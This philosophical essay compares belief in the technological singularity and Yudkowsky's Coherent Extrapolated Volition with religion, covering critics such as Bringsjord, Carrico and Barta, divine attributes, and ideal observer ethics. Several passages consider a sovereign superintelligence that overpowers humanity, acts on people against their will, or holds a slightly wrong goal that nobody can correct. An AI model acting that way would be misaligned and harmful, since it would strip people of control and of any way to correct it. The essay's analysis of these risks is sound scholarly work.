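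Defenders of the singularity replied with lists of its differences from religion, under titles such as "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". Hughes quotes one such list from Wikipedia. *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* (Singularity Utopia, 2011), by a pseudonymous enthusiast, contrasts faith in supernatural powers with "confidence in the powers of humans". Dvorsky himself, in Dvorsky and Naam's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, objected to a magazine article that had called the singularity a faith-based initiative.

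These replies show that the singularity would not be a miracle, but not that it will happen, since people can be far too confident in engineers. A list of differences has the same weakness as Smith's list of likenesses unless someone explains which items affect how likely the singularity is.

### The argument inside the joke

Spelled out, the joke runs roughly as follows:

1. Belief in the singularity has the shape of a religious hope: rescue from death, a new world, and a date not far off.
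2. Beliefs of that shape spread because they comfort people, whether or not they are true.
3. So this belief is probably false.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot gives the second premise its best support in *Software Immortals* (2012). She draws on the psychological theory of terror management, which holds that awareness of death produces a potentially crippling fear, and that people ease it by believing in immortality and in powerful protectors. On this view, belief in the singularity is a new way to ease that fear. Replying to Proudfoot, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen thought the resemblance to religion needed no such explanation, because even a staunch atheist absorbs the idea of an afterlife from the surrounding culture.

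Both explanations cover why people might believe in the singularity if it were false, but they don't show that it is false, as Proudfoot says in a footnote. Her objections to resurrection by computer are separate, and would be just as good if nobody had ever hoped for an afterlife. The traces left by the past are compatible with many different histories, so a future machine could not know which one to replay. It also might not care to, since it might feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

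The first premise covers only part of the belief. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) divides the singularity into three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, the sudden break that most resembles a rapture.

A wish for comfort is also an odd explanation for Yudkowsky's fear of extinction. A critic might answer that believing in doom flatters people who think they can prevent it. That may be true, but nearly every belief flatters someone, so the second premise would then apply to atheism as well.

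### When an origin counts against a belief

Judging a belief true or false solely by where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of how benzene behaves. Sigmund Freud thought religion grew out of wishes, and in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927) he called a belief an illusion when a wish was prominent among its motives. He added that an illusion need not be false, giving the example of a middle-class girl who believes that a prince will marry her, which has occasionally happened.

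Still, the origin of a belief should sometimes change our minds. If we learn that a sailor thinks the ship will sink only because of a pattern in the tea leaves, his belief gives us no reason to agree, and we go back to whatever we thought before. Agreement among many believers is also weaker evidence if they share a motive, such as a longing to escape death, because their judgments are not independent.

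Motive matters most where the evidence is vague and people have to rely on judgement. A participant in the 2012 discussion with Doctorow and colleagues quoted a remark by Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, that people who predict a utopian future always expect it before they die. When a prediction fits that pattern, we should distrust its date. Kurzweil's hope of living for ever is a good reason to check his timetable against one from somebody who doesn't share that hope, but a poor reason to doubt his figures for the number of transistors on a chip.

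Stross also wrote an essay tracing transhumanism to religious sources. In *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a thread on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter with little sympathy for transhumanism found the history interesting but considered the argument "guilt-by-association", which seems fair. Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity Says Author Rudy Rucker* quotes the novelist going further and calling the nerd joke "a defensive move". But Rucker was guessing at the mockers' motives, and neither their motives nor the believers' settle the matter.

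### How much a resemblance should count

A small calculation with invented numbers shows what the resemblance is worth. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that superintelligence will arrive this century, which is odds of 1 to 4. You then learn that belief in it resembles a religious hope. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

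new odds = old odds × P(resemblance if true) ÷ P(resemblance if false)

If a resemblance to religion is equally likely whether the belief that superintelligence is coming is true or false, it doesn't change the odds that the belief is true. Suppose instead that you would expect the resemblance 60 per cent of the time for a false belief and 30 per cent for a true one. Odds of 1 to 4, or 20 per cent, would then fall to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. If you then saw progress in AI that was twenty times likelier if superintelligence is coming than if it isn't, the odds would rise to 20 to 8, or about 71 per cent. Without the resemblance, they would have been 20 to 4, or about 83 per cent.

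Whether religious resemblance discredits a belief depends on how often true beliefs of this kind would also look religious, which is probably quite often. A machine that really could cure most diseases would attract people who are afraid of dying, and they would describe it in the language their culture uses for escaping death. Resemblance is stronger evidence against the claim that a computer will bring back dead relatives, because belief in that claim rests mostly on wanting it to be true and very little on the proposed mechanism.

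### The record of failed prophecies

A better argument relies on the record of past predictions rather than on psychology. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have been wrong every time so far. Camping predicted an earthquake on 21 May and the end of the world in October, and neither happened. Lindsey's forty years from 1948 ran out in 1988. Anyone who predicts that history is about to change completely belongs to a class of forecasters with a very bad record.

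AI forecasters have also made failed predictions. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello collected several in *Belief in The Singularity Is Fideistic* (2012). Good expected superintelligence by 2000, and in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted it for 2021. Vinge allowed thirty years in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and the human era had not ended when they ran out in 2023. Michael Shermer, a professional sceptic, wrote in *In the Year 9595* (2012) that the singularity was ten years away "and always will be".

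In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis fitted two curves to a list of milestones in cosmic and human history that he had compiled and Kurzweil had used to support the singularity. On an exponential curve, by 2022 a new milestone as important as the internet would arrive every six days, and infinite change would follow within a year. On an S-shaped curve, which starts in the same way and then levels off, the next milestone was due in 2033. Modis admitted that the data were weak and that some of the dates were his own guesses. Events have refuted the exponential curve, and the S-curve may well have failed too, because modern AI arrived before 2033.

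This record is a good reason to distrust dates and smooth curves, but it is weaker evidence about the underlying claim. Nothing anyone could observe on 20 May 2011 would have shown that Camping's prediction was on track. A forecast about AI has intermediate results, such as whether machines can hold a conversation, write a program or prove a theorem, and these can come early, late or never. If a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so any survivors would see a perfect record of failure. The list of failures is therefore weaker evidence against the next prediction of extinction than it looks, though this doesn't make that prediction any more likely to be true.

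Recent results have gone against those who mock AI predictions as wishful thinking. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of forecasts about AI. Members of the public and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in general prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Todd had been more bullish than most, but still predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. If wishful thinking had driven the forecasts, most of them should have been too high.

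Company leaders were the exception in Todd's data: they were slightly too optimistic, and they had the most to gain. Eighteen months is also a short time, the questions were about things like test scores and revenue, and nobody has yet scored a forecast about what happens after superintelligence.

### Bringsjord and the charge of faith

Bringsjord and his co-authors make a different accusation, that believers in the singularity have no adequate reason for their belief. This charge would stand even if the singularity happened tomorrow. They compare the singularity with the Resurrection, since both are weighty, unseen and remote in time, and they allow three ways of believing in such an event. A rationalist has a logically valid argument whose premises are all at least probable. An empiricist has perceived the event directly. A fideist believes with little or no evidence.

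Nobody has perceived a superintelligence, so the believer needs an argument. The authors take the best one to be Good's, as improved by the philosopher David Chalmers:

- P1. Human beings will create AI at the human level.
- P2. If they do, that AI will create AI above the human level.
- P3. If it does, the improved AI will create superintelligence.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Bringsjord and colleagues denied that the premises are even probable. Human minds, they argued, might process information in ways that no ordinary computer can, in which case P1 would be false. They wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine's attempts at language. They also said that no machine could take the mathematical specification of an arbitrary function on the whole numbers and write a program to compute it, even for functions set as exercises in introductory classes. And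 they said no believer had explained how superhuman intelligence would differ from human intelligence. They concluded that believers are fideists, but stressed that this "in no way implies" that the belief is false.

Vinge replied in the same volume that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He thought the programming challenge sounded feasible with the computers of 2012. For the missing definition, he proposed a machine that could pass for human in conversation, running at a much higher speed. The writer Michael Anissimov asked what reason there was to think that brains outdo ordinary computers in principle. A commenter in the LessWrong thread complained that the paper should give any reasons for thinking the singularity unlikely and leave faith out of it.

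Their standard of proof is also flawed, because a belief can meet it and still probably be wrong. If each of the three premises has a 60 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, then each counts as probable and the belief passes. But the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. The standard is also irrelevant to anyone who wants to prepare for superintelligence without being convinced that it is coming. A family can insure a house without believing that it will burn down, and a 22 per cent chance of a machine that could kill everyone is likewise ample reason to ask what its goals should be.

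The 2012 position on P1 was reasonable given the evidence at the time, but it is wrong now. Machines hold conversations far beyond any toddler's ability. Programming, the argument's example of paralysis, has become one of AI's strongest skills. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic credited its own model with over nine tenths of its code contributions in September. It remains logically possible that brains exceed computers in principle, but that possibility is much less interesting now that ordinary computers can do the things it was supposed to explain why they couldn't.

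P2 is in between. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). AI is therefore helping to build better AI, but it is still unclear whether it will soon do so without people, and how much faster that would be.

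No one has tested P3 directly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists researchers' objections to it, including doubtful assumptions about growth, shortages of computing power, physical limits, and limits on how far a system can improve itself. A sceptic should now examine these objections, none of which involves religion.

Progress in AI also adds no support to several other claims. A machine that proves theorems does not show that an uploaded copy of Moravec would be Moravec, that the universe is destined to wake up, or that a superintelligence would be kind. It also does not show that humanity's extrapolated wishes would agree, that a program could work out what they were, or that anyone should give it the power to act on them. Someone who believes in CEV because AI has been getting better at mathematics is relying on faith.

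### Löwith and Blumenberg

The joke touches on an older dispute about whether modern hopes in general are borrowed from Christianity. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that they are. In his view, the ancient Greeks thought events moved in cycles, while Jews and Christians taught people to expect history as a whole to move towards a final fulfilment. Modern thinkers, he argued, dropped God but kept the expectation and called it progress. He read Marx's working class, for example, as a chosen people and the classless society as a kingdom of God. His thesis would give a general explanation of the parallels that Geraci finds in the robotics books.

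Löwith's version is harder to dismiss than the joke because it does not depend on origins alone. Christians have a reason to expect history to end well, because they believe God has promised it. Someone who stops believing in the promise but remains confident has lost that reason. This is a strong objection to Kurzweil, whose confidence has to rest on trends instead of providence.

Hans Blumenberg answered Löwith in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966), denying that progress was Christian hope under another name. He argued that progress comes from what people do within history, whereas in Christian teaching the end breaks in from outside. The idea of progress also had worldly origins, such as the experience of astronomers, who needed observations from many generations and could see that later ones knew more. He thought Christianity had left behind a set of questions. Theologians had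 taught people to demand an account of where all of history was going, and when the Christian answer lost its authority, modern thinkers still felt obliged to give one. They did so by stretching a modest idea about the growth of knowledge to cover the whole of history. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea takes the place of an old one without inheriting its content.

His account lets a critic separate the parts of the singularity idea. Moore's Law began as an observation about chips, and Kurzweil stretched it into a story about the destiny of the cosmos. The story answers a question we learned from theologians, which is where history is going, and dropping it would leave the observation intact. The expectation that machines will surpass people at most mental work does not depend on that question, since it would matter just as much to somebody who had never asked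 it.

It is harder to tell how much religion influenced CEV. A religious inheritance may help explain why people want one procedure to settle what is good for all of humanity. But engineers in any culture, even one that had never heard of a Last Judgment, would face the problem of what to tell a very powerful machine to do.

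## God's attributes compared with those of the proposed AI

A machine could be very powerful and still have little in common with God as theologians describe him. Rowe's *Divine Power, Goodness, and Knowledge* (2009) explains that in the dominant theological tradition of Judaism, Christianity and Islam, God has unlimited power (omnipotence), perfect goodness (omnibenevolence) and unlimited knowledge (omniscience). 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Concept of God* (2018) lists other attributes that philosophers commonly add: God could not have failed to exist, never changes, and depends on nothing else for his existence (aseity). Believers also hold that he created the world and deserves worship.

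A sovereign AI running CEV would have, at most, limited versions of knowledge, power and goodness. It would lack the rest.

### Knowledge and power

CEV requires the AI to know a great deal about people, including things they hide from themselves, such as hatred of another person. It doesn't require omniscience, which Yudkowsky thinks is impossible. He writes that no amount of computing power could perfectly simulate a person, because quantum events make the same person's future branch in different ways. For example, he thinks it's impossible to predict that you will walk into a barbershop in Spokane five years from now, though he allows that he may have missed a shortcut.

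He also sees a moral limit on how closely the AI could simulate people, because a detailed enough simulation of a person might itself be a person. The AI may therefore have to use cruder models, which he worries could bias the results. An omniscient God would know what people were going to do without simulating them.

Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits prediction. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. After about ten days, a weather simulation does worse than a guess from historical records. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the error in the original measurements extends the forecast by one day, and measurements a million times as precise extend it by only twenty. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable in the same way, since individual neurons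 can behave chaotically.

One commenter replied that people also deal with the weather by preparing for whatever comes, and that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control. So an AI that couldn't predict the course of someone's life might still be able to steer it.

Omnipotence is harder to define than omniscience. Descartes seems to have thought that God could do even the logically impossible, which Aquinas and Maimonides considered incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* therefore focuses on a comparative definition, in which a being is omnipotent if no possible being could have more power overall. Power here includes opportunity as well as ability, so nothing could prevent an omnipotent being from doing what it set out to do.

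The AI would fall far short of omnipotence. It would need chips and electricity, it could not send a signal faster than light, and someone could always conceive of a stronger machine. But it would need enough power to stop a paperclip-maximizing AI and, if humanity's extrapolated volitions agreed, to change a background rule such as ageing.

### Goodness

Perfect goodness is the attribute the designers would most like to give the AI and the one they are least able to promise. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20 per cent of people would care about kindness once the AI had extrapolated their wishes. The other 80 per cent would not vote to be tortured themselves, but they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create and torture conscious minds. He calls this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

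Classical theists think God could not be bad, because they consider goodness part of his nature. The proposed AI would get its goals from people, through a procedure that other people had written. It might be very good, but only if people's wishes and the procedure were both good enough. Whether its conclusions would have any moral authority is a separate question.

### Existence, creation and worship

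The AI would depend on its programmers, its hardware and the human minds it had to consult, so it would lack God's aseity. Unlike an unchanging God, it might also be short-lived. Yudkowsky writes that if people's extrapolated volitions were against the whole scheme, the initial dynamic would replace itself or vanish "in a puff of smoke".

The AI also would not have created the world. In *God, concepts of*, Leftow (2015) describes an older idea of a more modest god, the Demiurge of Plato's *Timaeus*, who gradually improves material that already exists. An AI that abolished ageing would do something similar, so it resembles the Demiurge more than the God of Genesis.

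Unlike the attributes themselves, worship depends on how people respond as well as on what the machine is like. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, omnipotence is one of the attributes that make God worthy of worship. Power alone can't be enough, since volcanoes are powerful and we don't owe them worship. CEV doesn't need worshippers, and Yudkowsky warns people not to be in awe of its judgements. They would be rough answers, good enough for a statistical aggregate of humanity, and might not match the best decision of any actual person.

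### Carrico and the omnipredicates

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, thinks that scaling God's attributes down doesn't make them defensible. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (Carrico 2007), he calls omniscience, omnipotence and omnibenevolence the "omnipredicates" and matches each with something technology enthusiasts hope for. Superintelligence stands in for omniscience, superlongevity (living for a very long time, or forever) for omnipotence, and superabundance (plenty of everything) for omnibenevolence.

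Carrico's first premise is that the omnipredicates are incompatible. A being that could do anything could not know everything in advance, since it would be free to do something it had not foreseen. And it is hard to call a being good if it knows about every horror and could prevent them all. His second premise is that the technological hopes take their emotional force from the omnipredicates. He argues that enthusiasts have reduced God to something they can imagine, like a child who pictures him as an old man with a long beard in a stone chair. Carrico accepts that no technology could literally deliver the omnipredicates, but still concludes that the hopes are incoherent in principle.

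If the first premise is true, whether a machine inherits the problem depends on what produced the contradiction. An old puzzle is whether God could make a stone too heavy for him to move. Either answer seems to imply that there is something he can't do, which is a contradiction only because his power is supposed to be unlimited. A crane that can lift at most 1,000 tonnes can help build a 1,001-tonne block without paradox. Limits also remove the conflict between power and foreknowledge, because a machine that predicts a great deal, but not all of its own later decisions, can change its plans without contradiction.

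The problem of evil is more stubborn. Let K be the set of evils that a machine knows about, and P the set that it could prevent without causing something worse. If the machine is perfectly good, then

K ∩ P = ∅

meaning that no evil remains in both sets. An omniscient God knows about every evil, and an omnipotent one can prevent any that isn't necessary for some greater good, so a single pointless death is enough for a contradiction. A machine's K and P are smaller, and a pointless death outside them is no evidence against its goodness. A pointless death inside both counts against the machine exactly as it would against God. An adult who watches a toddler drown in a pond does not need to be omnipotent to deserve blame.

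A sovereign AI would have to answer for far more than one death it could have prevented. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want the AI to give civilisation emergency first aid without doing humanity's work for it. Some theologians give much the same answer when they say that God leaves room for human freedom. Someone grieving over a death that the AI had allowed might find this explanation no more comforting than the religious one.

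In *Maximal God*, the philosopher Yujin Nagasawa argues that God has the greatest consistent combination of knowledge, power and benevolence, whatever that turns out to be, rather than an unlimited amount of each. Such a God is coherent by definition. In a review of the book, Kvanvig (2020) objected to the inference from this definition to the possibility of God's existence. Other critics replied that the problem of evil defeats this reduced God as well, and Nagasawa defends his strategy against them in *The Maximal God and the Problem of Evil*. The critics have a point if this God is still powerful enough to prevent natural disasters such as earthquakes.

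Carrico's second premise is about psychology. If someone longs for two things and the idea of one is contradictory, it doesn't follow that the idea of the other is too. For example, an inventor who dreams of perpetual motion, which is impossible, may still build a very efficient engine.

His pairings are also loose. In the comments on the version of *A Superlative Schema* (2007) on Carrico's blog, Amor Mundi, Anne Corwin pointed out that a very long-lived person could still be crushed by a truck, and so would not be omnipotent. Carrico replied that he meant correlations, not exact parallels. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (Carrico 2013), he widened superlongevity to "supercapacitation", which also includes enhancement and uploading. He lists Friendly AI there under superintelligence, as a counterpart to God's omniscience, and still pairs God's goodness with material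 plenty. His scheme therefore has no category for good goals, the attribute that matters most to CEV.

CEV also differs somewhat from the hope Carrico describes. In a reply to the transhumanist Giulio Prisco, published by the think tank IEET, he wrote that theologians used the omnipredicates, such as omniscience, to contemplate a being beyond human understanding, whereas enthusiasts expect technology to free humans from their own limits. Under CEV, the machine could have the extraordinary powers while people remained ordinary humans.

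Transhumanists disagreed about how to answer Carrico. Cannon (2009), in *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies*, agreed that superlatives were nonsensical but denied that transhumanism relied on them. Michael Anissimov, whom Carrico quotes in Amor Mundi's *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009), embraced all three as very difficult goals worth attempting. Carrico replied that Anissimov wanted either better medicine, software and manufacturing, which almost nobody opposes, or something at odds with them that had nothing to do with science. This leaves out differences of scale, which can justify treating things of the same kind differently, as governments do with fireworks and hydrogen bombs.

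### Barta's three optimal properties

Walter Barta looks for a contradiction in the scaled-down attributes themselves. In a draft paper, *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence* (Barta 2023), he replaces "omni" with "opti". A godlike superintelligence would be as capable, as intelligent and as well aligned as a physical thing can be, where "aligned" roughly means good. His argument has six premises:

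1. If a godlike superintelligence exists, it is optimally capable.
2. If it exists, it is optimally intelligent.
3. If it exists, it is optimally aligned.
4. In a physical system, if optimal intelligence and optimal alignment do not coincide, then a machine with optimal intelligence or capability is not optimally aligned.
5. If they do coincide, then at the optimum no intelligence or capability comes at the expense of alignment.
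6. At least some intelligence or capability does come at the expense of alignment.

It follows that no godlike superintelligence exists. The logic is sound because premises 5 and 6 rule out the coincidence, and premise 4 then rules out the alignment that premise 3 requires.

In support of premise 6, Barta argues that trade-offs are normal in engineering and that a single case would be enough, and he suggests four. Observing the last undiscovered particle might take so much energy that it destroyed the observer. The machine might discover that morality has no basis and stop caring about it. Its own inventions might make kind behaviour uncompetitive. Or it might grow so strong that it saw morality as a code for the weak. Barta says these all deserve some credence because nobody can strictly disprove them. But the argument needs premise 6 to be true, and four speculative stories with a little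 credence each don't establish that. The particle is the most convincing of them, but a well-aligned machine could skip the experiment. It would then have less than optimal knowledge, as Barta says, but nobody would be worse off.

There is a larger problem with the word "optimal". Suppose, in invented units, that a machine's capability c and alignment a must satisfy

c² + a² ≤ 1

As Barta concludes, no machine can then score 1 on both capability and alignment. But a machine with capability c = 0.1 could have alignment a = 0.995. If humanity's combined capability were 0.001, that machine would be a hundred times as capable as humanity and almost perfectly aligned. Engineers call every point on the boundary Pareto optimal, meaning that you can't get more of one quantity without giving up some of the other, and they choose one of these points to build at. Barta mentions that no heat engine reaches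 100 per cent efficiency, but heat engines still power ships across the Atlantic.

The missing 0.005 should worry us. While a slightly inefficient engine just burns more fuel, a slightly wrong goal in a machine that controls the world, and that nobody can correct, might ruin everything. The outcome depends on how steeply the harm rises as alignment falls, and none of the six premises bears on that. Barta wants "airtight proof" that an aligned superintelligence is conceptually possible before anyone tries to build a superintelligence of any kind. That may be good advice, but the danger of a misaligned machine is enough to justify it without the theological argument.

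### Kelly on the limits of intelligence

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, used trade-offs to argue against the idea of "a superhuman AI god". He described intelligence as a collection of abilities that no single scale can rank. A squirrel, for example, remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. A mind designed to do everything would, he thought, do each thing less well than a specialist. He found no evidence that intelligence could increase without limit, noted that temperature, space and speed are all finite as far as science knows, and asked why humans might not already be at the maximum. He also objected to "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress, arguing that nobody can cure cancer just by thinking about it because processes in living cells take time.

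Kelly acknowledged that he could be wrong. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to his essay, found his argument unconvincing and concluded that machine intelligence would almost certainly surpass ours eventually.

Recent progress in AI has weakened parts of Kelly's case. Models have reached a score on FrontierMath that probably no single mathematician could match, because the test covers so many branches of the subject, so humans are not at the maximum there. His point about specialists is also weaker now, since the general-purpose models that write code for AI companies also translate and prove theorems. His attack on thinkism is still more convincing, because some of the fastest progress has come in mathematics and programming, where a machine can check its work without waiting for cells to grow.

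Kelly is very likely right that intelligence has limits, but a sovereign AI could be well within them and still overwhelm us. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay imagined an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually able and conscientious people, each thinking at a hundred times normal speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. No army could resist such an AI, even though it wouldn't be omniscient and might be unable to forecast next month's weather.

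### "Not a god"

Yudkowsky denies twice in the 2004 paper that his machine would be a god. He first does so just after his remark about an external god: "And no, a Really Powerful Optimization Process is not a god." He considered that name more accurate for a Friendly AI than "artificial intelligence", which he thought was misleading. The second denial answers people who asked where CEV would get so much power. He repeats that the machine is not a god, but adds that it "could tear apart a god like tinfoil" and gives this as his reason for extreme caution.

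The second answer makes more sense as advice about how to regard the machine, since it offers no reassurance to anyone worried about the machine's power. Yudkowsky writes that imaginary gods argue with people, give them orders and demand allegiance, whereas humanity needs a CEV that will "shut up and help". If a god is something that people ought to revere and obey, he is right to deny that the machine would be one. He is also right by the standards of classical theism, since the machine would be made, limited and fallible.

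A critic can accept all this and reply that people living under the AI would care about its power relative to their own. Carrico quotes C. S. Lewis, who wrote in *The Abolition of Man* that humanity's power over nature is "a power possessed by some men", who may or may not let others profit from it. A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay made a related point, that clever people can't do whatever they like to others largely because people of similar intelligence would stop them. Physical limits on a sovereign AI would not replace that restraint. No possible being could be stronger than God, whereas the AI would only be stronger than everyone who actually existed. That difference matters greatly in theology, but it would matter little to villagers whom the AI had decided to move against their will.

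The AI's limits could still matter if they allowed a rival to exist. Two omnipotent beings arguably could not coexist, because if one tried to move a feather while the other tried to keep it still, they could not both succeed. Very powerful machines that fell short of omnipotence could coexist and might restrain each other. But Yudkowsky's plan is to start a Friendly AI before anyone else creates a superintelligence, so it would begin without an equal and might well prevent one from appearing.

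## Whether extrapolated volition takes the place of divine judgment

Power alone would not make the machine a moral judge. Believers also look to God to decide, or at least know, what is right, and some critics suspect that CEV gives a computer that role. Philosophers have long tried to keep the judge's point of view without relying on God, and their best-known attempt looks much like CEV.

### Firth's ideal observer

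In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that statements about right and wrong are about the reactions of an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial. On his account, "It was wrong to lie to Ann" means that any ideal observer would disapprove of the lie.

A summary from the Swiss university EPFL lists six characteristics of the observer. He knows every non-moral fact. He is omnipercipient, meaning he can vividly imagine all those facts, including what an act would be like for each person it affected. He is disinterested, with no stake in the matter, and dispassionate, so anger or affection does not sway him. His reactions are consistent. In every other respect he is a normal human being.

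Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because defining "wrong" as "what someone who knows what is wrong would disapprove of" would be circular. Yudkowsky avoids the same circularity in CEV. He points out that you can't ask what definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier. For the same reason, the AI has to begin by giving people more facts and more time to think, and then work out what those people would mean by wisdom, rather than begin by making them wiser.

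Firth himself said that any believable account of an ideal observer will be "a partial description of God" (quoted by Ben-Moshe in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*). The description is partial because the observer has God's knowledge and impartiality but no power, and does not have to exist.

Ben-Moshe thinks Firth's observer is so remote that people have no way to find out how it would react and no obvious reason to care. He prefers the impartial spectator of Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist. In Smith's account, we learn to see ourselves through other people's eyes, discover that real onlookers are often ignorant or biased, and imagine a better one. At first this spectator may be fair only by the standards of his own society, so that among slaveholders he weighs only slaveholders' interests. Ben-Moshe argues that a universal spectator, who considers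 everyone an action affects, can then develop. CEV starts from real people, as Smith does, but the extrapolation could end as far from us as Firth's observer.

### God, the observer and the forecast

According to divine command theory, God's verdict makes an act right or wrong. Other theists think that it only reveals what is right. Griffin (1980) argued that "right" can't simply mean whatever God wills, but that we can deduce what is right from God's will, because a being who perceived everything would have to sympathise with everyone impartially. This argument already uses the ideal observer as its test of rightness. Bass (2023), in *Divine Command Theory without a Divine Commander*, concludes that the ideal observer theory is better, other things being equal, because it does not need God to exist.

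The verdict of Firth's ideal observer is right by definition, whereas CEV is a forecast and can be wrong. CEV also relies on an improved version of each of us rather than on an observer separate from everyone. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, therefore lists "ideal advisor" theories, in which the adviser is a better-informed version of yourself, among the views closest to extrapolated volition.

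A forecast of what people would want is a factual claim, and it doesn't by itself show that they ought to get it. Pamela Sue Anderson, who criticises ideal observer theory from a feminist standpoint, thinks the ideal agent only imagines having crossed this gap between fact and value.

Ideal observers might also disagree. The philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Ben-Moshe cites, thought that if they agreed on only some questions, the truth would lie somewhere between objectivism and relativism. CEV has a similar limit, since it gives the AI nothing to do where people's extrapolated wishes do not cohere.

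### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The modern version replaces the gods' love with God's commands. *Ethics and God* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2025) illustrates it with school shootings. If God forbids them because they are wrong, something other than his command makes them wrong. If they are wrong only because he forbids them, his command looks arbitrary, and he could have made them right by commanding them. *Euthyphro Dilemma* points out that theories basing morality on God's intentions, desires or emotions face the same problem. It therefore also arises for a theory that bases morality on what people would want. The question then is whether an outcome is right because extrapolated humanity wants it, or whether extrapolated humanity wants it because it is right.

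If an outcome is right because extrapolated humanity wants it, then extrapolated humanity takes God's place as the source of morality, and the machine is more like a prophet. Humanity's verdicts would be less arbitrary than bare commands, because extrapolated people would have reasons for what they wanted. They might forbid torture because it hurts, for example. But if the pain is what makes torture wrong, it is wrong whether or not they forbid it. And if 80 per cent of them were content to let others torture conscious minds, as Yudkowsky fears they might be, allowing torture would be right on this view. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that, and writes that there are things he would refuse to help people get even if their volitions were coherent.

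Suppose that extrapolated people want the outcome because it is right. CEV would then be a way of detecting what is right, and a critic could show that it had got the answer wrong. In his later account, Yudkowsky compares the builders of an AI to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object to an AI programmed with the other's figure, but they could agree to let it weigh the evidence. The comparison works well if moral questions have answers to discover, as the question of the electron's mass does. Even then, we would need some reason to think that people get better at finding those answers when they know more and think faster, since a clever bigot might only get better at defending what he already believes.

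Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's questioners, was uneasy that CEV did not rule out a majority disenfranchising a minority. Yudkowsky attributed this unease to a sense that some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that CEV leaves them to a majority vote. He replied that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from the people who believe in them, because "it isn't recorded anywhere else". If he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to program the rights in directly, but it addresses how a machine could learn about rights, not whether those rights would still hold if the majority voted against them.

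Yudkowsky also planned for the discovery of a moral truth. If an argument is so compelling that anyone with an open mind must accept it, extrapolated people would accept it and CEV would act on it. The only moral truths CEV would miss are those that no human could ever find convincing. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, Yudkowsky asks what would make such a truth morality, rather than just a command on a stone tablet, such as "Thou shalt murder". A believer could answer that God may know moral truths that humans are unable to appreciate. If so, CEV could work perfectly and still miss them.

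Yudkowsky answers the dilemma in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). He starts with the usual atheist argument that killing babies would not become good if God changed his mind, so goodness does not come from God's mind. He adds that changing any other physical thing would not make it good either, and concludes that rightness is logical, like a number. Arbital illustrates this with six apples on a table. The apples have no tags marked "6", and a pill that made you count seven would not add an apple. Likewise, a pill that made you want to murder people would not make murder right. On this view, "right" refers to a fixed and enormously complicated function, which your brain computes imperfectly and a good extrapolation would compute better.

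This deals with one version of the arbitrariness problem. If an AI drugged everyone into wanting slavery and then extrapolated their wishes, slavery would still be wrong. But Arbital fixes the function separately for each person. Suppose Ada and Ben would still disagree about farming animals after learning every fact and hearing every argument. "Right" would then mean different things when each of them said it, and a result pooled from all of humanity might match neither meaning.

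An example in the 2012 essay makes this worse for CEV. Three people find a pie. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks they should each have a third, and Xannon thinks fairness means taking equal account of everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy, because it would be circular to define fairness as whatever everyone thinks is fair. Rationally Speaking (2013), a philosophy blog, called his treatment of the pie "exactly right". CEV is much closer to Xannon's proposal, since it improves everyone's ideas and then looks for agreement among them.

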